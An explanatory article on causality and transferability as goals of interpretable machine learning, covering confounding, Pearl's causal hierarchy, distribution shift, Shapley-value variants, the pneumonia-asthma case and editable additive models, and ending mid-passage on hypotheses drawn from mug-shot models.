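# Causality and transferability as goals of interpretable machine learning

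## What do causality and transferability mean as goals of interpretability?

Interpretable machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make predictive models, or their outputs, understandable to people. Researchers want this for several reasons, including to find out whether the patterns a model has learned reflect causes in the world and whether the model will keep working when circumstances change. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton named these two goals causality and transferability in 2016. Both arise from a limit on what ordinary testing can show about a model.

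### What a test score guarantees

Many models in practical use come from supervised learning. A developer collects examples, each pairing an input (a scan, a loan application) with the correct output, or label (tumour or no tumour, repaid or defaulted). A learning algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs closely match the labels, and the model can then produce outputs for new inputs. A model could do well on its training examples by memorising them, so the developer keeps some examples out of training and uses them to test the model. This held-out test set is drawn at random from the same distribution as the training data, where "distribution" means the probability of each combination of input and label.

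The score on that set is an estimate, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out of what. The developer can compute the empirical error, the average penalty over the n test examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong output, for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The developer wants to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average penalty over an endless supply of examples from the same source. The average penalty on the test examples is a sound estimate of R(f) if those examples played no part in building the model, are independent draws from a single distribution, and are numerous enough.

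How many is enough follows from a standard result in probability, Hoeffding's inequality. For one fixed prediction rule and penalties between 0 and 1, the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) < R̂(f) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.012. A developer whose model errs on 8% of the test set can therefore be 95% confident that it will err on less than 9.2% of further examples from the same distribution. This holds even if nobody understands the model, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

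The guarantee is still narrow. It covers average performance, so it doesn't identify which examples the model gets wrong. It also assumes a rule fixed in advance, so developers weaken the guarantee when they keep consulting the same test set while improving a model. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes an extreme case in which someone generates many predictors that guess at random, keeps those that beat 50% on the held-out data, and lets them vote. The vote scores above chance on the held-out data but no better than chance on new data. Most importantly, the guarantee covers only further data from the same distribution. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue more generally that any stronger conclusion, such as that a model has mastered a task or found out something about the world, needs extra assumptions, and that whoever draws the conclusion has to supply evidence for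 them.

### Why people ask for more than a score

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that if people still ask for an interpretation when they have a supervised model's score, they must want something the score doesn't measure, since scoring requires only predictions and correct labels. Lipton attributes this demand to a mismatch between the formal objective of supervised learning, which is performance on the test set, and the real-world consequences of using the model. For example, a firm that automates hiring wants productive employees and also wants to act ethically and legally, but it has no simple function for ethics or legality that an algorithm could optimise.

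Lipton identifies five goals of interpretability in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness (giving a human decision-maker useful information beyond the model's output), and fair and ethical decision-making.

The 2018 revision of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds an example that involves both causality and transferability. Suppose the only orange objects in a collection of images are basketballs. An image classifier trained on the collection might learn to label every orange object a basketball. Its accuracy on held-out images from the collection would be high, because every orange object in those images is also a basketball. But being orange does not make an object a basketball, so the classifier would mislabel a pumpkin, an error that no test set from the collection could reveal, however large.

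Lipton's argument shows that people want something more than a score, but it does not show that interpretations provide it, and he is careful about this distinction. Better metrics might close part of the gap without any interpretation. If trust, another of the five goals, is only confidence that a model performs well, then a sufficiently accurate model already deserves it and interpretability is unnecessary for that goal. Ten years later, researchers still complain about scores. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, call benchmark accuracies and win rates "behavioral snapshots" and want interpretation to become part of evaluation, provided that its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They acknowledge that the field has not yet earned trust in that role.

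### Causality

Supervised learning finds statistical associations between variables in observed data, but researchers also use its models in the hope of learning about nature. Lipton gives the example of simple regression models, which might reveal strong associations between thalidomide and birth defects, or between smoking and lung cancer. Thalidomide and smoking do cause these conditions, but an association can also arise because an unobserved third factor affects both variables. Lipton says people hope to draw hypotheses from a model and then test them. One project Lipton cites used regression trees and Bayesian neural networks partly because they might give clues about how bodily signals and emotional states affect each other.

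In 2016 Lipton wrote of hypotheses that scientists could "test experimentally", but the 2018 version of the article says only "test". The earlier wording is more demanding. A scientist can test a hypothesis by looking for the same association in new data, where a misleading association may well reappear, whereas an experiment changes something to see what effect it has. The 2018 version also says that medical researchers look for causal associations that can guide interventions, so Lipton probably didn't intend the shorter phrase to weaken the requirement.

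An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside rather than observing that it has that value. The difference matters when there is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them associated even if neither affects the other. Lipton mentions that a linear model's coefficient for vaccination, as a predictor of flu, can be positive or negative depending on whether the data also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

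In a hypothetical town, half the people are old, and 80% of the old and 20% of the young get vaccinated. The vaccine halves everybody's risk of flu, from 20% to 10% among the old and from 4% to 2% among the young. Four in five vaccinated people are old, so the flu rate among the vaccinated is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%. Only one in five unvaccinated people is old, so their rate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 4% = 7.2%. A model given only vaccination status will correctly predict more flu for the vaccinated.

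Now let the town vaccinate everybody. The rate becomes 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%, and if it vaccinates nobody, 12%. Both calculations use the same risks within each age group and differ in the weights. As Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) show in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, observing averages over the other variables as they occur among people who happen to have X = x, whereas intervening averages over them as they occur in the whole population:

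P(flu | vaccinated) = Σ P(flu | vaccinated, age) P(age | vaccinated)

P(flu | do(vaccinated)) = Σ P(flu | vaccinated, age) P(age)

The second formula works here because age is the only confounder and the data include it. When a confounder is missing, collecting more data of the same kind will not reveal the vaccine's effect. This is why, as Lipton notes, methods for inferring causes from observational data tend to rest on strong assumptions.

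The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged such questions in a hierarchy of three levels. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note from the University of California, Los Angeles, explains the levels with everyday examples.

| Rung | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y given x) | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? |
| Intervention | P(y given do(x)) | If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured? |
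| Counterfactual | P(y under x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred) | I took aspirin and the headache went. Would it have gone without the aspirin? |

Knowledge from a higher rung answers questions on lower rungs, but not vice versa. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised learning on the first rung and multi-armed bandits, algorithms that learn by trying actions and recording the results, on the second. Causality as a goal of interpretability therefore means trying to learn a second-rung fact from a first-rung model. Interpreting the model can suggest a candidate, but confirming it takes an experiment or assumptions strong enough to replace one.

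### Transferability

Transferability is a model's ability to keep performing well when its inputs or setting differ from those in training and testing. Lipton points out that people apply learned skills in unfamiliar situations, whereas developers usually judge models on a random sample of the data they already have. The setting may change on its own, as when an online shop adds products and its customers' tastes shift. Acting on the predictions may also change the setting, a danger Lipton illustrates with a model that predicts death from pneumonia. Finally, someone may have a reason to defeat the model, for example by altering an image imperceptibly or manipulating a credit score.

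Such a difference is called distribution shift. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines it as any case in which the training and test distributions differ, and classifies it by which part of the distribution has changed.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Under label shift, some labels become more or less common, but the examples of each label look the same as before. In a bad winter, for instance, more patients have flu, with the usual symptoms. Under concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, so the same input now needs a different label. This happens when the shop's customers who used to buy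 one kind of product come to prefer another. Inputs from a different distribution than the training data are called out-of-distribution.

These categories depend on which features one considers. Adding pumpkins to the collection of images does not change the relation between a whole image and its correct label, since a photograph of a basketball still shows a basketball. But it greatly changes the relation between the colour orange and the label. The shift would be mild for a model that uses shape and ruinous for one that uses colour, even though the two could have had identical scores on the original test set.

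The same thing happens in the flu example. In a second town, where old and young people get vaccinated at equal rates, 6% of vaccinated people get flu, compared with 12% of unvaccinated people. A model trained in the first town that relies on vaccination status alone would rank the second town's residents by flu risk in the wrong order, even though the vaccine works equally well in both towns.

Lipton is less explicit about how interpretation is supposed to help with transferability than with causality. The passage only describes the failures. It implies that a person who can see which features a model relies on may recognise that one of them will not be reliable in the new setting, and can say so before anything goes wrong. This requires that the interpretation identify the model's rule correctly and that the person know enough about the new setting to judge it. A developer who already has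 labelled data from the new setting could measure the error there directly, so the case for interpretation is strongest where such data do not yet exist.

### Transparent models and post hoc explanations

Lipton divides ways of interpreting models into two groups, transparency and post hoc explanation. A transparent model is simple or modular enough for a person to follow how it reaches its output. A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Common forms are a sentence justifying the output, a list of similar past cases, and feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its contribution to the output. For images, feature attribution often produces a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that would most change the output if altered.

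*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) compares a transparent model with an opaque one, using records from Portuguese schools. The transparent model is linear and predicts a pupil's mathematics grade, on a scale from 0 to 20, from the grade in Portuguese. It predicts 10.46 for a pupil with an average Portuguese grade, plus 0.77 for each point above the average, so both numbers are easy to interpret. A three-layer neural network that uses all the available features predicts better, reducing the mean squared error on the test set from 16.0 to 8.9, but its individual weights don't correspond to anything in particular about pupils or schools. Learning from the network requires studying its behaviour as a whole, which is the purpose of post hoc methods.

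Neither family is inherently safe. Lipton points out that a linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. A saliency map describes the model only near one input and may look quite different if a single pixel changes. If people tune a method until its explanations satisfy them, it may produce explanations that are plausible but misleading.

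### Causes in the world and causes in the model

The word "causality" covers two questions in this literature. One is what causes what in the world, such as whether vaccination prevents flu. The other is what inside the model, or among its inputs, causes its output, such as whether the entry for vaccination changes the predicted risk. Janzing and colleagues separate these questions by distinguishing the true features of an object from the numbers the algorithm receives as input. An algorithm's inputs trivially cause its output, but this does not show how the features are causally related in the world. The quantity the model predicts may even be a cause of the features used to predict it.

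In the school model, raising the Portuguese grade in the input by one point always raises the predicted mathematics grade by 0.77. This does not establish that extra lessons in Portuguese would raise anybody's mathematics grade, since diligence or a quiet place to study could affect both grades. The 95% confidence interval, from 0.63 to 0.91, expresses uncertainty about the size of the association, and a larger sample would narrow it without making the association any more causal.

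The two questions are easiest to confuse in feature attribution. Janzing and colleagues consider a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input, and data in which the two inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, which is ½ above the average. Shapley values, a common attribution method, divide this difference between the inputs by fixing one input and averaging over the other. If the average uses the values that normally accompany the fixed input, each input gets ¼, because x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1. If the other input varies independently, x₁ gets ½ and x₂ gets 0. Janzing and colleagues hold that only the second procedure is right, because only it measures how changing an input affects the output. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues instead that the choice depends on the application.

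Janzing and colleagues have the stronger argument if the goal is to know what the model does. But an explanation that is "true to the data" also reveals less than the phrase suggests. Freiesleben and colleagues criticise interpretability research for conflating auditing a model with learning about the phenomenon behind it, and they find that even a method suited to the second purpose reveals only associations unless further assumptions are added. So an experiment on the model, however clean, cannot show that vaccines work, and a randomised trial of the vaccine cannot show whether a given model uses vaccination status.

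Pearl's rungs apply to each question separately. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use them to sort research on the internal workings of language models, with refusal of harmful requests as their example. If a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output) predict whether it will refuse, that is an association. If researchers overwrite the activations and the rate of refusal changes, that is an intervention, and it shows that the edit affects refusal on the prompts they tried. Whether the edit would have stopped a particular harmful answer the model gave is a counterfactual question. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next, but researchers' wording often obscures the difference. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them.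 They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its findings. For example, "encodes" may mean a correlation in one paper but suggest a mechanism in another.

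## When is a learned pattern a fact about causes?

A much-cited example comes from a project of the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals hoped to admit the high-risk patients and treat the low-risk ones as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

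The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. Another method in the project learned readable if-then rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

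If the rule learner had found this pattern, the network had surely found it too. The researchers knew several ways to correct the network, such as retraining it without the asthma feature, but they were reluctant to use it because they could not tell what other patterns of this kind it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the network would recommend sending them home. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

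The explanation of the pattern is itself a causal hypothesis, and it came from the doctors' judgement. A later account, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), is more cautious. It says that asthmatics "probably" went straight to hospital or intensive care, and probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner and sought help faster. Neither account separates the effect of direct admission from that of noticing symptoms and seeking help sooner.

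### A true pattern that answers the wrong question

Suppose, with invented numbers, that asthmatics with pneumonia die at a rate of 20% under ordinary care and 5% in intensive care, and that 90% of them get intensive care. Their overall death rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. Among other pneumonia patients, nearly all of whom get ordinary care, the rate is 11%. A model that predicts a 6.5% risk of death for asthmatics and 11% for everybody else is accurate, and it will also be accurate on a held-out test set.

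The link between asthma and a lower death rate may be causal, unlike the association in the flu example, which came from a confounder, age. Suppose the other patients resemble the asthmatics in every respect except asthma. Then asthma does lower the death rate in these hospitals, because it leads doctors to provide intensive care, which prevents deaths. If an experiment could give people asthma at random, fewer of them would die, as long as the doctors kept to their policy.

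Triage based on the model changes the care that asthmatics get. A hospital deciding whether to send them home needs P(death | asthma, do(ordinary care)), which is 20%. The model estimates P(death | asthma), which is 6.5%, an average over the care that asthmatics currently get. If the hospital withheld intensive care because of that estimate, deaths per thousand asthmatics would rise from 65 to 200, so using the model would make its prediction false. Strictly, the hospital needs the risk under both kinds of care, since the benefit of intensive care is the difference between them, here 15 percentage points.

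The 6.5% figure is right for other purposes, because whether the model is correct depends on how it will be used. Caruana mentions an insurer that has to set aside money for patients' future care. The insurer doesn't change anyone's treatment, so it should use the pattern, and deleting the pattern would make the insurer's forecasts worse.

The records may not contain the number needed for triage. In the example, one asthmatic in ten gets ordinary care, but doctors probably choose the mildest cases for it, so the death rate in that group would understate the 20%. If every asthmatic went to intensive care, there would be no such group. Caruana gave a similar case in a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal. When a hospital gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain heart conditions, its records can't show what would have happened to those patients without it.

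### Reading an effect off a curve

Two decades after the original project, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of its datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a generalized additive model. This is a transparent model that adds up separate contributions from the features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

When y is death or survival, g is the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Each fⱼ is a curve that turns one feature, such as age, into points of risk. The second sum adds a term for each of a few pairs of features, ten in this case, and each term can be drawn as a heat map. To get a patient's risk, a reader looks up the points for each term, adds them to the constant β₀ and converts the total to a probability. One extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7.

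The additive model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a much less readable method. The differences are small, but using a readable model did not reduce accuracy on this dataset. The model had also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma. In the invented example, the log odds are −2.67 for asthmatics and −2.09 for the others, so the asthma term would put asthmatics' log odds 0.58 below everyone else's.

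Such a curve gives an exact account of what the model does with a feature. For models that do not split into terms, the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed the partial dependence plot. To draw one, an analyst takes every record in the data, sets the feature of interest to a chosen value, leaves the other features alone, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. If S is the feature of interest and C stands for all the others, the plot shows

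g_S(x_S) = ∫ g(x_S, x_C) dP(x_C)

For a purely additive model this recovers the feature's own curve, shifted by a constant.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that this formula is the same as Pearl's "back-door adjustment", the calculation that gave the vaccine's effect in the flu example. So a partial dependence plot can show a causal effect. It does so if the model is close to the true expected outcome and the other features satisfy the back-door criterion. The criterion refers to a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, and it has two parts:

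1. No feature in C is an effect of X_S, whether direct or indirect.
2. The features in C block every back-door path, meaning every path between X_S and the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into X_S.

Adjusting for age blocks the path "vaccination ← age → flu", because within an age group the path no longer creates an association. A collider is a variable to which two arrows on the path point. A path through a collider is closed unless somebody adjusts for the collider. Adding features to a model can therefore create a misleading association as well as remove one.

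The asthma curve fails the first condition. The 46 features include wheezing and blood oxygen level, and asthma can affect both. *Causal Dependence Plots*, a 2023 paper, proves that partial dependence plots show only "natural direct effects", the effects of changing one feature while the others keep their existing values. The asthma curve therefore omits any effect that asthma has through wheezing or low blood oxygen.

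A more basic problem for triage is that the hospital intervenes on care, but the model has no feature for care. If the records included the ward, an analyst could set it to ordinary care for every asthmatic and average the predictions. The average would be 20% only if the model's features captured everything that influenced both the choice of ward and the chance of death, including how ill the patient looked to the doctor on duty.

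*A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) notes that observational data alone can neither verify nor refute the back-door criterion. Somebody has to know or assume how the variables affect each other to judge whether the criterion holds.

Zhao and Hastie try this on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that air pollution does not affect any of the other predictors, such as crime or distance from the centre, and that those predictors block all the back-door paths. Under these assumptions, the plots suggest that pollution makes little difference to prices until it reaches a fairly high level, where prices drop. They leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from a confounder they missed. With data on 398 car models, different algorithms gave opposite directions for the effect of acceleration on fuel economy. Zhao and Hastie recommend the plots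 as a source of causal hypotheses and warn against using them in place of a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

### Three versions of the Shapley value

A partial dependence plot describes a model's average behaviour. People often want to know why the model gave one particular output, and many use Shapley values for this, usually through a software package called SHAP. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For a model with n features, feature j receives

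φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other features, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. In words, reveal the features one at a time, record how much the expected output moves when feature j appears, and average over every possible order. The scores add up to the gap between this output and the average output.

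The formula does not settle how to average over the features that are still unknown. Take the earlier model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ again, but let both features follow a standard normal distribution with correlation r. Under the conditional version, which averages over the values that usually accompany the known feature, knowing x₂ shifts the expected output from 0 to r·x₂, while learning x₂ after x₁ changes nothing, so

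φ₂ = ½ (r·x₂ − 0) + ½ (x₁ − x₁) = r·x₂ / 2

and x₁ gets the remainder, x₁ − r·x₂/2. If r = 0.8, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the scores are 0.2 for the feature that the model uses and 0.8 for the one it ignores. The interventional version, which Janzing and colleagues defend, lets the unknown feature vary independently and again gives x₂ zero.

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) object that an attribution of zero is sometimes wrong too. The interventional version sets one input without changing the others, so it measures only direct effects and gives no credit to a root cause that acts through another feature. They describe a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. For two days at 13 °C, one in autumn and one in winter, the interventional version gives identical explanations, although 13 °C is cool for autumn and mild for winter.

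They propose a third version, v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. The intervention takes place in the world, so the other features change as they really would. The versions compare as follows for the model f = x₁.

| Version | Expected output once x₂ is known | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | r·x₂ | r·x₂/2 |
| Interventional | 0 | 0 |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | r·x₂ | r·x₂/2 |
| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ or a third variable causes both | 0 | 0 |

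The causal version agrees with one alternative or the other, depending on the direction of a causal arrow. The joint distribution of the two features is the same in every row, so an analyst can't infer the direction from it and has to get it from another source.

The choice also depends on the purpose of the analysis. *Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box*, which relates brain scans to age and cognition, leans towards the conditional version because it uses the model only to study associations. The interventional version would involve imagining one brain region growing or shrinking arbitrarily while the others stayed the same.

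Even the causal version shows only how the season affects the number of rentals the model predicts. This matches the effect on actual rentals only if the model represents the causes correctly. For the pneumonia model, all three versions would describe a prediction of death under current care, so none would recover the 20%.

Simulations make it easiest to see how badly a causal reading can go wrong, because the true effects are known. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate 10,000 customers who do or don't renew a subscription. They train a standard model on eight features and compare its SHAP values with the effects they built in. According to the SHAP values, customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew, and customers with bigger discounts are less likely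 to. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and bigger discounts slightly raise the chance of it. Both SHAP results are distorted by a variable missing from the data, how much the customer needs the product.

The model also shows advertising as helpful, although it has no effect. In this case the data include all the confounders, but the model used advertising as a summary of them. By contrast, the model learns roughly the right curve for the state of the economy, because the economy varies independently of everything else that matters. Dillon and colleagues say that such independence is uncommon unless the data contain some experiments.

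Double machine learning can repair the estimate for advertising. One model predicts advertising from the confounders, and a second predicts renewal from the same confounders. A third step tests whether the first model's errors predict the second model's errors. The test gives no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). This correction works only if the confounders are known and measured, so it would not repair the estimate for bug reports.

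### Attributions with causal knowledge built in

Applied researchers still interpret attributions causally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists three kinds of statement found in published papers, including the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its score. According to the paper, no standard attribution method supports any of them without strong further assumptions. Attributions can also be a poor guide to causes within a model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), attribution rankings of a language model's internal features poorly matched the measured effects of intervening on them.

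One response is to supply the causal knowledge explicitly. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients and is independent of what they eat for breakfast.

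By this equation, a patient with a glucose reading of 125 who ate 20 units of carbohydrate has diabetes with a probability of about 96%. For a patient with the same reading who ate 100 units, the probability is below 0.01%, because breakfast alone accounts for the reading. A good model must use breakfast in this way, so ordinary Shapley values show carbohydrate lowering the risk of diabetes. This does not mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Glucose is a collider, an effect of both breakfast and diabetes, so taking it into account creates an association between them even though there is no confounder.

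Statisticians use the term suppressor for a feature like breakfast, which improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example. If x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, a model recovers the signal s exactly by computing x₁ − x₂. The two features get weights of equal size, although x₂ contains no information about s. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical case in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model may need age to judge whether a reading is unusual.

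Transparent models have this problem too. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) show in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* that additive models, the kind used for pneumonia, can give prominent curves to suppressors. Their remedy bases each feature's importance on its own relation to the target. Martin and Haufe object that such remedies miss features that matter only in combination. For example, if y = x₁·x₂, the importance of each feature depends on the other.

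Martin and Haufe instead modify the Shapley formula. When they assess one feature, they treat the others as set by intervention, so associations that run through a collider disappear and breakfast gets a score of zero. But glucose keeps its high score, even though it is an effect of diabetes and lowering it would not cure the disease. A high cc-Shapley value is therefore not evidence that a feature causes the outcome. *Causal SHAP* (2025) goes further and scales each feature's score by its estimated causal effect on the target. Glucose would then also get a score of zero, which is correct for planning a treatment but doesn't help explain why the model predicts diabetes.

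Both methods need a causal diagram. Martin and Haufe presuppose one, while *Causal SHAP* uses an algorithm to infer it from data, which moves the untestable assumptions into the algorithm. In *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) argues that a true causal model of the relevant system is necessary and sufficient to answer the questions people ask of explanations. The proof defines a correct answer as one that matches the true causal model, which makes the result less surprising. Such models are hard to obtain in practice, and Karimi calls for much more work on discovering them.

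*The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a review, identifies a strand of research that takes a more modest view and uses explanations to pick out experiments worth doing. On this view, a wrong causal interpretation leads only to a failed experiment, provided that someone runs the experiment before acting on the interpretation.

### Repairing a readable model by hand

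Caruana and colleagues instead propose finding the asthma pattern and changing it. Each term in their model averages zero over the training patients, so an editor can delete one without shifting the general level of predicted risk. The editor can also redraw the curve so that asthma raises the score. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors make these edits with a mouse.

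In one of their cases, a physician edited a model trained on 26,564 children to predict which of them should be treated for sepsis. The physician smoothed away a peak in risk at a body temperature of around 96°F because they knew of no physiological reason for it. They also flattened a dip between 103 and 104°F, which might have reflected doctors waiting to see whether a fever drug worked, because they feared the model would underestimate how sick these children were. The physician said, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

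These edits are plausible, but they add expert opinion to a model whose other curves are estimates. In the invented pneumonia example, deleting the asthma term would give asthmatics the same 11% risk as everybody else, which is still far below 20%. To reach 20%, the editor would have to raise the term from −0.58 to +0.70. Calculating that value requires knowing the risk under ordinary care, which the hospital doesn't know. The researchers of the 1990s didn't know it either. Caruana and colleagues write that one could change the asthma weight "from negative to positive (or to zero)", but the two changes would give very different predictions.

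Measuring accuracy on validation data is also not a reliable way to distinguish good edits from bad ones. GAM Changer recomputes the model's accuracy after each change, which helps to catch accidents. But the validation records come from hospitals where 6.5% of asthmatics died, so an edit that set their risk to 20%, the correct figure for triage, would count as an error and score lower than a worse edit. Wang and colleagues evaluated the tool with seven data scientists, who found it easy to use and suited to their work, but this does not show whether edited models lead to better decisions.

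Correlated features complicate this further. Suppose that in the invented hospital every asthmatic wheezes and nobody else does. The model could then put the whole −0.58 on asthma, or −0.29 on asthma and −0.29 on wheezing, with identical predictions. If an editor sets the asthma term to the correct +0.70, the first model predicts 20% but the second only 16%, because its wheezing term still carries half of the old pattern. Real features overlap less neatly, but Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, find the same ambiguity in simulated data. They replaced one of the three direct causes of an outcome with a variable further back in the causal chain. The test error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, but the model's explanation of which features matter changed. They suggest showing experts several equally accurate models instead of one.

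Because of this overlap, Caruana advises against simply removing asthma from the data. A model retrained without it can relearn part of the pattern from features that correlate with asthma. He recommends keeping such a variable during training, so that its own term can absorb the pattern, and editing that term afterwards. This should help when the features are only loosely related, but if they are closely related, the term absorbs only part of the pattern and the editor has to look for the rest in other terms. GAM Changer helps by displaying the features correlated with the one being edited.

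Caruana's main reply to doubts about editing is that an unreadable model has the same faults, but people can't see them. The rule learner of the 1990s revealed only the asthma pattern. The additive model also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana later added heart disease to the list. He suspects that these patients, like those with asthma, get faster and more aggressive care, and that the old neural network had learned all these patterns without anybody noticing. In the 2024 interview, he said that every model ever trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the model's purpose.

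This is a good argument for being able to inspect a model, but a weaker assurance that inspection will be enough, because readers notice the patterns that contradict what they already believe. Any doctor would question the asthma rule. In the subscriber simulation, the pattern for bug reports looks just as odd, but the equally false benefit of advertising looks like common sense, and Dillon and colleagues remark that a company could easily discover the mistake only after spending the money. Caruana and colleagues are careful about interpreting their own model, which shows jumps in pneumonia risk at about the ages of 67 and 86. They list overfitting, correlation with other variables (recorded or not) and real changes such as retirement or a new insurer as possible reasons, and say that answering the questions raised by the curves will take further investigation.

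## Have hypotheses drawn from models survived experiments?

A decisive test of the asthma pattern would randomly assign asthmatics with pneumonia to ordinary care, which would be unethical. Researchers have tested other hypotheses, drawn from neural networks, by editing the DNA of mouse cells, treating infected mice with new compounds and altering pictures of faces, and several survived. The evidence is best in biology, where experimenters can often change the very thing that the model receives as input. But many of the experiments show only that a model's predictions were right, and a model can predict correctly even when people explain its predictions wrongly.

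### From a model to an experiment

A project of this kind has five steps, and each can go wrong.

1. Researchers train a model to predict an outcome. It may predict badly, or it may predict well by using a quirk of how somebody collected the data.
2. They extract a pattern from the model. The explanation method may misdescribe the model, or people may read their own ideas into its results.
3. They turn the pattern into a hypothesis about the world. "The model relies on X" becomes "changing X would change Y", which may be false if a confounder produced the association.
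4. They intervene on X. The intervention may change other things too, or the setting may differ from the one the hypothesis is about.
5. They compare the result with a control. Without a control, they can't tell whether the outcome would have happened anyway.

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, separate the first three steps from the last two. They ask that a generated hypothesis be understandable and empirically plausible. A hypothesis proposes that some feature h(x) of an input x, such as how well groomed a face looks, matters for an outcome y. It is plausible if h(x) correlates with y in new data, and true if changing only the part of x that h(x) depends on would change y. They don't require truth at this stage because they think that would be too strict. On Pearl's ladder of causation, plausibility is on the first rung (association)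 and truth is on the second (intervention).

### Judges and defendants' faces

Ludwig and Mullainathan's own example concerns judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. By law, the decision should depend on the risk the defendant poses. They trained a neural network to predict the judge's decision from the defendant's mug shot alone. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of being jailed 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The gap between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

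This shows that something in the face is associated with the decision, but not what. To find out, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a second network to generate realistic mug shots, then adjusted the generated faces in small steps to raise or lower the first network's prediction. This produced pairs of artificial faces that look alike but have very different predicted chances of detention, for example 13% and 41%. Comparing pairs of real mug shots would suggest many false leads, because two real mug shots differ in many ways, most of them irrelevant to the judge.

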